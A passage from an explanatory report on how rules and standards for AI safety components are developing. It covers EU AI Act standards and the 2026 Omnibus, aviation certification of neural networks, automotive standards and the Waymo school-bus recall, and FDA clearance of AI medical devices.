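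Accuracy and robustness are further behind. One document was meant to cover both, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, still lists a combined draft with the date January 2027. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now assigns that document's number to transparency, and accuracy has a separate project that began only on 4 August 2026. Robustness will presumably get its own document too.

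| Subject | Document | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, gives presumption of conformity |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began in August |
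| Robustness | Originally part of prEN 18229-2 | Combined draft with accuracy listed for January 2027 |

No harmonised standard sets a numerical threshold for robustness. The published one covers management, and good management does not guarantee that a company's detector works well. Europe has also adopted an international technical report on the robustness of neural networks, but Tamponi and colleagues describe it as a generic overview of methods.

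The missing standards probably won't set a single number for all systems either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, and no single miss rate would suit both a forklift and an exam-marking system. But the Commission has asked for verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options. A general standard could also require providers to choose a threshold, justify it and test against it, much as the European rules for fully automated vehicles do.

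### The 2026 Omnibus

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for safety components of products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The Parliament and Council argue that standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old dates could have raised companies' costs unnecessarily. This is a fair point, since a small firm that misjudged what "appropriate" meant might have to repeat its tests a year later. But companies help write the standards, so some of those who benefit from a delay can also influence how long the work takes. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the robustness standard is delayed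 again, unless legislators intervene.

If a system was already on the market before the start date, its manufacturer can also keep selling new units of the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. This gives companies a reason to leave an old detector unchanged even when an update would make it safer. It is also unclear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant change.

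The Act divides product laws into two lists. Article 15 applies directly to products covered by the first list, such as medical devices. For products covered by the second, such as aircraft, lawmakers have to write corresponding requirements into each sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from the first list to the second, and the Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15, as well as the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

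The argument for the move is that a forklift maker would otherwise have had to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same brake. Machinery also has its own hazards and long-established procedures, so a single set of rules might be cheaper and easier to follow. The Parliament and Council say protection should stay consistent with what the Act provides.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and the Omnibus's preamble lists three provisions for this purpose. They also say that workers don't know how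 fully the Act's safeguards will carry over.

The timing weakens the objection, because the Act's duties had not begun to apply to machinery and will not apply to other products until the same day in August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, the postponement will have delayed workers' protection by a year, but the move to the Machinery Regulation will not have delayed it further. If the Commission is late, forklifts will be covered only by general machinery law while medical devices have binding rules on robustness. The content of the Commission's rules is also uncertain. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, notes that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

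Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. But Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. Relying on the AI Act standards is also of little use for robustness, because neither the robustness standard nor the machinery requirement it would satisfy exists yet.

Ståhl and Romani also worry about the definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus has changed. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger people. The forklift's automatic brake clearly counts. A camera that only warns the driver is harder to classify, because its maker might call it a convenience even though a driver who relies on the warning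 could hit someone if it failed. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude even AI-supported braking.

### Building to unfinished rules

Engineers designing a forklift for sale in 2029 cannot look up the robustness requirement it will have to meet, but they can prepare for the parts that are unlikely to change. Any version of the rules that reflects Article 15 should favour redundancy and a safe way to stop. Both are expensive to add later because they need sensors, wiring and space on the truck. Engineers can also plan for logging now, since records of the truck's images, detector outputs and brake commands can help investigators explain a near miss, whatever format the final standard prescribes.

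The team can write down the detector's operational design domain, the expected disturbances, the chosen metric and the largest acceptable drop in performance. If the final rules require a different metric, well-labelled test data will let the team recalculate the results without returning to the warehouse. Schnitzer and colleagues' list of 40 risk sources is a useful check, but they call it a minimum, and a forklift team would have to add distribution shift. A safety case built with the AMLAS method would present most of this material in a form an assessor could follow.

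The team has clearer requirements to meet for attacks than for accidents. A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The draft cybersecurity standard also has a planned publication date. Dust, failing lamps and reflective vests are much more likely than attacks to cause trouble in a locked warehouse, but the team has to choose its own limit for them. It could start from an industrial machinery standard, as Kurzidem and colleagues did for their robot arm, and ask the warehouse's workers whether they accept the result.

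## What must a learned component show to be certified for aircraft?

Aviation authorities usually join a project while engineers are still designing it, so aircraft makers learn what the regulator wants much earlier than the forklift team, which has to guess. For a learned component, the authorities want evidence that the training data cover the intended conditions, that the model handles new and disturbed inputs, and that it still works once installed. In early December 2026, the standard that would specify this evidence was still a draft, and Europe's proposed rules were not final. For now, learned components can get approval only for jobs where a failure is unlikely to kill anyone.

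### How ordinary software gets approval

Airborne software is usually certified under a standard called DO-178C. Both the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software's function failed. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, lists five classes of failure severity. Each has a design assurance level, which determines how much evidence the developer needs.

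| Level | Worst result of a failure | Accepted rate per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may crash | 1 in 1 billion | Every condition, shown to change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous: a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
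| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | No set amount of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | Nothing |

The rates apply to whole systems, and DO-178C sets none for the software itself. Nobody can test a program for the billions of hours needed to verify the rate in the top row, so the standard calls for evidence of how carefully people wrote and checked the code.

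Suppose a system must warn the pilot when the aircraft is in the air and another aircraft would reach it within a minute. With distance in kilometres and closing speed in kilometres per minute, an engineer can write this as one line:

if airborne and speed > distance: alert

Traceability means an auditor can go from a requirement to the line of code that implements it, and from that line to the tests that check it. The auditor can also trace in the other direction, so a line with no requirement needs an explanation.

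Structural coverage measures how much of the code runs during testing. Engineers write tests from the requirements and record which parts of the program they exercise. A part that never runs may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. At level A, a line that triggers an alert only when two conditions are both true needs three tests. In the first, both conditions are true and the system alerts. In each of the other two, a different condition is false and the system does not alert, which shows that each condition affects the result.

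### A network with nine numbers

Now suppose a developer trains a small network to replace the comparison of speed and distance. For a distance d and a closing speed v, it calculates

a = ReLU(0.9v − 1.1d + 0.2)

b = ReLU(−0.4v + 0.7d + 0.5)

score = 1.3a − 0.8b + 0.1

It alerts when the score is above zero. An auditor will not find the one-minute limit in these nine numbers, because no single number represents it. The networks the FAA has in mind have thousands of weights, which nobody can trace to a requirement either.

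Coverage is no more useful. Every input runs all three lines, so a single test reaches every statement, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out for neural networks in general. A stricter auditor might count each ReLU, and the final comparison with zero, as a decision that can go either way. Two tests are then enough:

- An aircraft 1 km away, closing at 5 km a minute, makes a positive and b zero. The network alerts.
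- An aircraft 8 km away, closing at 2 km a minute, makes a zero and b positive. The network stays silent.

Both answers are right, and the coverage is complete even by the level A criterion. Yet the network also gives no alert for an aircraft 8 km away that is closing at 8.5 km a minute and would arrive in 56 seconds. The mistake comes from the values of the numbers in the network. Every test uses these numbers, but coverage does not measure whether their values are right. An engineer could not fix the mistake by correcting one line, because changing any of the numbers would also change the score in other encounters.

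### The gaps that the industry listed

SAE International, an American engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. In April 2021 it published a review of existing standards, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its concerns. Existing standards rely on people writing down the requirements and the design, whereas a learned component gets much of both from data. The data may have gaps. Unintended behaviour is harder to predict and find, and designers and pilots may be unable to explain an output. The statistical measures used for models also fit poorly with conventional systems, where a part is judged either to meet its requirement or not.

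These weaknesses in the standards don't show that learned components are unsafe. But a developer who followed DO-178C exactly could complete every required document for the nine-number network without noticing that it misses fast aircraft.

### What the draft standard adds

The committee's solution is a draft standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It keeps the existing standards and adds a layer between the whole system and its software. Development follows a W shape made of two Vs. On the way down each V, engineers break requirements into smaller ones and design to them, and on the way up they check the results. The first V produces a trained model, and the second puts it into the aircraft's hardware and software.

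Engineers start by defining the operational design domain. For the small network, this might be distances up to 20 km and closing speeds up to 15 km a minute. The domain is harder to define for a camera, because it has to include conditions like haze and low sun. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA expects such definitions but gives developers no further guidance on them, and proposes its own method.

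The next step is to set requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and to split the data into three separate sets, as in the AMLAS method. Engineers can record which data and training run produced each version of a model, which provides some traceability even though nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. If someone later reported the missed alert, engineers could check whether the training data included fast aircraft at long range. The draft allows only supervised training, which uses labelled examples, and the model must stop learning before it goes into service.

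Verification then has to show generalisation, meaning that the model performs well on inputs it did not train on. EASA's guidance, which has shaped much of the same process, asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds". One textbook bound assumes that training could have produced any of N different models. With probability 1 − r, the true error rate of the model it did produce is at most t above its error rate on n training examples, if

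n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/r)) / (2t²)

Nine numbers of 32 bits each allow 2²⁸⁸ different networks, so ln N is about 200. If t is one percentage point and r is 0.001, the developer needs about a million examples to train a network that does one comparison. For a network with a million weights, the formula gives about 110 billion examples.

A separate test set makes the problem much easier because the engineers are judging one finished model, so N is 1 and 34,539 examples are enough. Researchers have tighter bounds for the training data, but independent test data, which EASA also requires, will probably remain the main evidence. In either case, the formula assumes the aircraft will meet the same mix of inputs as the data contain, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

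Robustness is the other property to verify. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's concept of robustness covers small changes to the input, noise, and behaviour in adverse or abnormal conditions. They mention tests on difficult data and mathematical guarantees as possible evidence. The methods described earlier, from attacks to formal proofs, could all contribute.

The last step is implementation. Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller computer on the aircraft, which may round numbers differently. The draft requires them to show that this conversion preserves the model's performance. They have to test the software and the chip together, not just separately.

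### A standard that keeps slipping

The draft's first edition goes no higher than level C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, such as whether pilots will trust a warning too much.

The limit also makes sense because, by the rule of three, level C is roughly the strictest level at which testing is practical. At level C and below, a manufacturer can therefore test the finished system against its target and rely less on documents about how it was developed.

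The committee has had trouble finishing even this limited edition. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At that time the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a meeting planned for 7 December. A companion report with worked use cases is due in June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may not have those examples.

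### Europe's proposed rules

A standard becomes more useful once a regulator accepts it as a way of meeting the law, and in Europe that law is also unfinished. EASA published a proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its connection to the AI Act resembles the new arrangement for machinery. Article 108 of the Act amends European aviation law so that aviation rules must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA describes the proposal as a response to those requirements, which include Article 15 on robustness.

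In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people:

| AI level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts by itself under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention |

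This scale is separate from the letters A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A system that only advises a pilot can still cause serious harm if its advice is bad and the pilot has seconds to react. NPA 2025-07 covers levels 1 and 2, with general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

The assurance part includes robustness testing. EASA's earlier guidance defines the aim of assurance as confidence that a component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and has "sufficient" generalisation and robustness. "Sufficient" is no more precise than the AI Act's "appropriate", but in aviation engineers can make it specific. The aircraft's safety assessment classifies the hazard, and they can derive a miss rate from that classification, as in the runway-sign calculation. A forklift maker could do something similar with an industrial standard,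 but an authority might not have agreed to the starting point.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA had not yet published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. Until the rules are final, applicants work under special conditions that EASA sets for individual projects, based on its guidance.

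In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper extending its guidance to level 3 systems, including operations where the responsible person is elsewhere or not present at all. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Reinforcement learning fits badly with the process described above because there is no fixed set of labelled examples to check. The model's own actions help determine which situations it learns from, and many of these may exist only in a simulator. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. The paper is guidance and doesn't permit anyone to fly such a system. The joint committee expects to publish its own analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

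### The American approach

The FAA wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. In its roadmap, it expects existing regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, though developers will need new ways to show that they comply. "Learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, may need new regulations and is a lower priority. A manufacturer can collect data in flight and retrain a model, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, so the monthly retraining imagined for the forklift would be expensive.

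The roadmap also calls for treating AI as a computer rather than a colleague, because otherwise it becomes unclear who is responsible. Under the roadmap, when automation takes over a pilot's task, the designer becomes responsible for that task.

The FAA and an applicant agree on the evidence for a new technology in an issue paper, which they negotiate for one project. Collins Aerospace negotiated one for a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude. The company chose this function because the stakes were low. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, and the network is at level D. Collins supplied a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper stating how such evidence could meet the regulations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the issue paper did not relax the requirements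 on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger system.

EASA worries that the draft standard will arrive too late to support the European rules. The FAA thinks it focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties they can measure on that model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The nine-number network supports the FAA's view, since a well-documented process could have produced it. But measurements cover only the conditions in the test data, and someone has to check how the developer chose those conditions.

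Negotiating project by project is flexible, but the next applicant may have to start again. A bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the FAA to plan improvements to the process and turn subjects that recur in issue papers into stable policy.

### Methods that grew out of the rules

Some engineering is done largely because regulators asked for it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies collision avoidance, where a huge table already gives the correct advice for every situation. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store nearly the same information in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

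A safety net corrects these errors. The developer runs the network on every entry in the table and saves the correct answers for those it gets wrong. In flight, the system checks this short list first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. For the nine-number network, the list would include the aircraft at 8 km closing at 8.5 km a minute. Christensen and colleagues tested the idea on two simplified open-source systems. In the best designs, the network got at least 97% of entries right. The combined system was right on every entry in the table and was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table in one case and more than ten times smaller in the other.

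The guarantee covers the points in the table, but a real encounter usually falls between them. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions, though only for a restricted set of speeds and times. The full tables for real aircraft are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for cameras that detect other aircraft or people in a warehouse.

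Christensen and colleagues chose the network because of the memory limit, and they cite EASA's demand for safety by design to justify the safety net. An engineer who cared only about avoiding collisions might have added the safety net anyway, but the prospect of certification was a reason to do the work now. The influence of certification is clearer in a two-year project that the EU funded and EASA managed. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the results, the project aimed to find concrete ways of meeting the new assurance objectives. Chip designers are also preparing for these objectives. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a neural-network processor whose compiler follows existing aviation guidelines, because its designers expect the new standard to build on them.

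### Engineers who wrote the demands

Industry also influenced the regulator. EASA developed the W-shaped process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes neural networks for cockpits. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* acknowledges that the agency used findings from their two joint projects in its first guidance. Daedalean was also seeking approval for its own product, so it helped shape the test it would later have to pass. The joint standards committee includes regulators and universities, but its two chairs come from Airbus and the electronics company Thales.

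There were good reasons to work with companies on this. In 2020, few people outside such companies knew how to build a neural network for an aircraft, and a regulator working alone might have demanded full structural coverage and learned nothing from it. The risk is that companies favour requirements they can already meet. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents also made people more suspicious of close relations between manufacturers and regulators. An open consultation reduces the risk somewhat, but the 1,800 comments on a technical draft probably came mostly from people in the industry.

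Engineers supplied most of the technical content of the standards. Regulators gave them a reason to agree on it and decided which uses to allow.

### Slow approval and narrow uses

Certification can take years. Daedalean developed PilotEye, a camera system that detects other aircraft, with the American manufacturer Avidyne. Avidyne applied for level C approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that Daedalean later expected approval by the end of 2024 or early 2025. In June 2025, three and a half years after the application, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* described certification as still under way.

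These dates don't show how much of the delay was due to the regulators and how much to the product. Either way, delay can lead to deaths as well as higher costs. A pilot without such a system has to spot other aircraft by eye, and a camera that misses some of them could still spot others that the pilot misses. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that separate American and European procedures could make learned components too expensive to develop. Their employers would benefit from cheaper approval, but the two sets of procedures do duplicate work.

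EASA also won't initially accept learned components for more critical uses (levels A and B), and the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for them. In 2024 the FAA thought the regulators might have common methods for high-criticality systems in three to five years. Until then, manufacturers have a reason to use learned components mainly for advice that a pilot can check or ignore.

This caution is easy to defend for a camera, whose errors nobody can list in advance, but harder to defend for collision avoidance, where a safety net can check every entry in a table. The draft standard's first edition excludes collision avoidance as too critical, however strong the evidence for a particular network, because a wrong instruction could make two aircraft collide.

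## How do the rules for road vehicles and medical devices affect engineering?

Aircraft makers have to convince a regulator that an aircraft is safe before anyone flies in it. In the United States, a company can put driverless cars on the road without federal approval of their software, and it can sell most AI medical devices by showing that they resemble earlier devices. Engineers can therefore release improvements quickly, but some faults are discovered only in use. For example, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses more than a year ago, and it is still unclear how well the company's recall worked. American medical regulators now approve some updates in advance, which may suit machine-learning components better.

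### Approval before sale and recall afterwards

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A manufacturer decides how to test against them, labels the car as compliant, and starts selling it. NHTSA tests some cars afterwards. It can also order a recall for a safety defect, even if the car meets every standard. Some states add conditions, such as California's permits for driverless cars.

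In Europe, Japan and many other places, a public authority has to approve each type of vehicle before sale. Under a 1958 UN treaty, these authorities recognise each other's approvals, so a carmaker doesn't need a new one in every country. Engineers there have to explain their evidence to someone outside the company before launch, and may have to seek approval again when they make a major change. Engineers in the United States can change the software without waiting for approval, and the main risks they face are recalls and lawsuits.

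The National Academies want manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe enough before broad use, so that regulators no longer wait for accidents before investigating. The Academies suggest oversight similar to the review boards for experiments on people. This would probably catch some faults earlier, even though testing before launch can't demonstrate that a system's death rate is very low.

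### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving that should fit both systems. It issued them as two texts with matching technical requirements, one a regulation under the 1958 treaty and the other a "global technical regulation" under a 1998 treaty that the United States has joined.

The regulation was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July that gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had put the date about a month after the June vote, but a UN official quoted by CTV News also expects the regulation to take effect in January.

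The United States voted for the global technical regulation on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but the vote did not change American law. A country that votes in favour has to put the text through its own rule-making process, which may produce a different rule or none. The American delegate had said in January that her government would publish the draft for public comment. Until NHTSA turns it into a federal rule, American carmakers can treat it as a guide.

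According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible, and their cars must record safety data. Engineers have more freedom over design but must do more work to produce evidence. However, approval authorities may judge similar safety cases differently.

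Some basic definitions are also unsettled. In May, experts discussed a proposal to count animals as "other road users", and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. Engineers who train a detector have to decide which objects to label before the definition is settled.

### What four standards require

Standards, which are voluntary in the United States, give engineers more detailed instructions. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). A high controllability score means that people can hardly prevent the harm. The sum of the three scores determines how strict the development process must be. Totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 give levels A, B, C and D, while lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

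One hazard is that a driverless car moves off while children are crossing in front of a school bus. Severity is 3, and controllability is also 3 because nobody in the car can brake. If the car spends less than 1% of its driving time near school buses, exposure is 2 and the hazard gets level B. If it spends between 1% and 10%, the hazard gets level C. A company that averages exposure over the whole day may therefore choose a less demanding level than one that considers only the school run.

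ISO 26262 works best when engineers can specify correct behaviour. If a detector runs exactly as trained but misses a child, it has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. But engineers still need the standard for the camera, the chip and the code that runs the model.

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken. The standard directs engineers to look for "triggering conditions", such as reflective clothing in headlights, and to sort driving scenarios by whether they are dangerous and whether they are already known. Engineers then change the design or restrict its use to deal with the known dangers, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. For a learned component, this search matters at least as much as its average score, although nobody can tell how many dangerous scenarios are left to find.

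Both standards predate the current interest in learned components, so ISO published a supplement, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements for the model from the vehicle's hazards, set requirements for the training data, analyse likely errors, test the model, assemble an assurance argument and monitor the model in use. The process resembles AMLAS. A team that knew about reflective clothing could require a certain number of night-time images of it, but would have to choose the number itself.

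UL 4600 starts from the safety case for a whole self-driving vehicle. It contains long lists of topics and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor checks the result. UL 4600 also requires "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that could expose a false claim in the safety case. For example, a company that claims its cars almost never pass a stopped school bus must count the times they do and reconsider the claim if the count is too high, but none of the four standards sets the limit.

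### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. The table combines dates from Waymo, NHTSA, the Austin school district and American accident investigators.

| Date | What happened |
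|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new software, which most of its driverless cars receive in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
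| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school travel times |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes another bus, this time after a remote worker's mistake |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its cars moved while waiting for school buses. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved. The improvement in one part exposed a weakness in another, which engineers could easily miss if they tested each part separately. Waymo fixed this by making the software prioritize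 staying stopped over getting out of the way.

Waymo left blank the space on the report form for the federal standard involved. The cars had broken state traffic laws, and NHTSA handled the matter under its authority over defects.

The fault was also rare enough to escape ordinary road testing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, or some 17 million miles between mid-September and mid-November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault in that time, about one for every 1.4 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile test drive would have had an even chance of producing no citations. Cameras and police surely missed some cases, so the fault's real rate was higher. Staged encounters with school buses would have found the fault much more quickly.

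The regulator's influence on the fix is unclear. NHTSA opened its investigation 13 days before the committee's decision, but Waymo says that its own monitoring had found the first known case, and that its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA's effect on the recall seems clearer. On 24 November, its head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether the company had fixed the software and would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided to file one eight days later. The cars already had the fix, so the recall didn't change them, but it put Waymo's explanation on record, where NHTSA could check it.

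The main advantage of this system was speed. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could update them in 12 days without contacting other owners. A forklift maker whose customers keep their trucks offline would need much longer.

### Did the correction work?

Austin's cameras recorded 19 violations by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Five of them came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the updates, so these five don't prove that the fix failed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, so about five more came after the update was complete. In December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours around seven buses that the district provided, and an official told the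 magazine that two or three violations followed.

The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigation board, reports that the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The November fix could not have prevented this mistake. Engineers could reduce the risk by making the car stay put whenever its own sensors still detect a stop arm, whatever the remote worker says, though this would sometimes leave it stuck.

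NHTSA's inquiry, opened in November 2026, covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA knows about happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) also points out that the total is not public.

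If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 25 in the 50 weeks after it, the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.5. But Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If all 25 incidents happened by the end of that month, the rate at first fell only to 1.3 a week, and most of the improvement came later, perhaps from changes outside the recall. To determine how much of the improvement came from the recall, NHTSA would need the date of each incident and the number of school buses the cars encountered.

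It would also need a definition of success. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. Austin's cameras record this about 7,000 times a year, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. The school district wanted Waymo to guarantee that its cars would obey the law, so cars that met the company's standard might still fail the district's.

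A school police official told the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymo cars "were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, since a software update changes thousands of cars rather than the behavior of one ticketed driver. But every car in the fleet can repeat the mistake until the engineers find the right change.

### Clearing a medical device by comparison

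The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before they go on sale, but it mainly checks whether each is as good as an earlier one. This route is called 510(k), after a section of American law. The manufacturer names a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question, and provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. New kinds of device and the riskiest ones must take other routes.

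Comparison with a predicate gives engineers a concrete answer to how robust a device must be, but it can also let standards slip. Suppose each new tumour detector finds one percentage point fewer tumours than its predicate, a difference that a small study could easily miss. If the original found 95%, its eighth successor would find 87%, even though every manufacturer had shown its detector to be roughly equivalent to the one before. Performance can also improve along the chain, but the comparison doesn't require it.

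Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports on an analysis of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The FDA had cleared 877 through 510(k). Public records showed a clinical performance study for only 56% of the 903. For almost a quarter, the manufacturer said no such study had been done, and for the rest the records were unclear. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age. Manufacturers may have given the FDA data that it did not publish, but a hospital often can't tell from the public record whether a device will work on its own patients.

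### When a hospital buys a new scanner

A hypothetical device scores CT scans of the head for signs of bleeding and alerts a doctor if the score is above 1.5. On the hospital's old scanner, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for healthy patients and 3 for patients with a bleed. The hospital then buys a scanner that processes images differently. This makes bleeds fainter in the model's input, and their average score drops to 2.

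Of every 1,000 patients, 100 have a bleed. The results are as follows.

| Situation | Bleeds missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 7 | 60 |
| New scanner, same model | 31 | 60 |
| New scanner, alert above 0.5 | 7 | 278 |

The model misses more cases with the new scanner, but the number of false alarms stays the same, so doctors may not notice the change. Lowering the threshold restores the old miss rate but more than quadruples the false alarms, which doctors might start to ignore. The manufacturer needs to retrain the model on images from the new scanner.

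Testing the retrained model also takes time. Suppose it finds 93% of bleeds, and the manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90%. For an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 450 patients with a bleed. A hospital that scans 30 heads a day would take five months to find that many. If the hospital kept using the old model without adjustment during that time, the model would miss roughly 110 more bleeds than it would have on the old scanner, though doctors would spot some of them. The manufacturer could collect scans faster from several hospitals, and the hospital could stop relying on the alerts in the meantime.

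### Approving an update in advance

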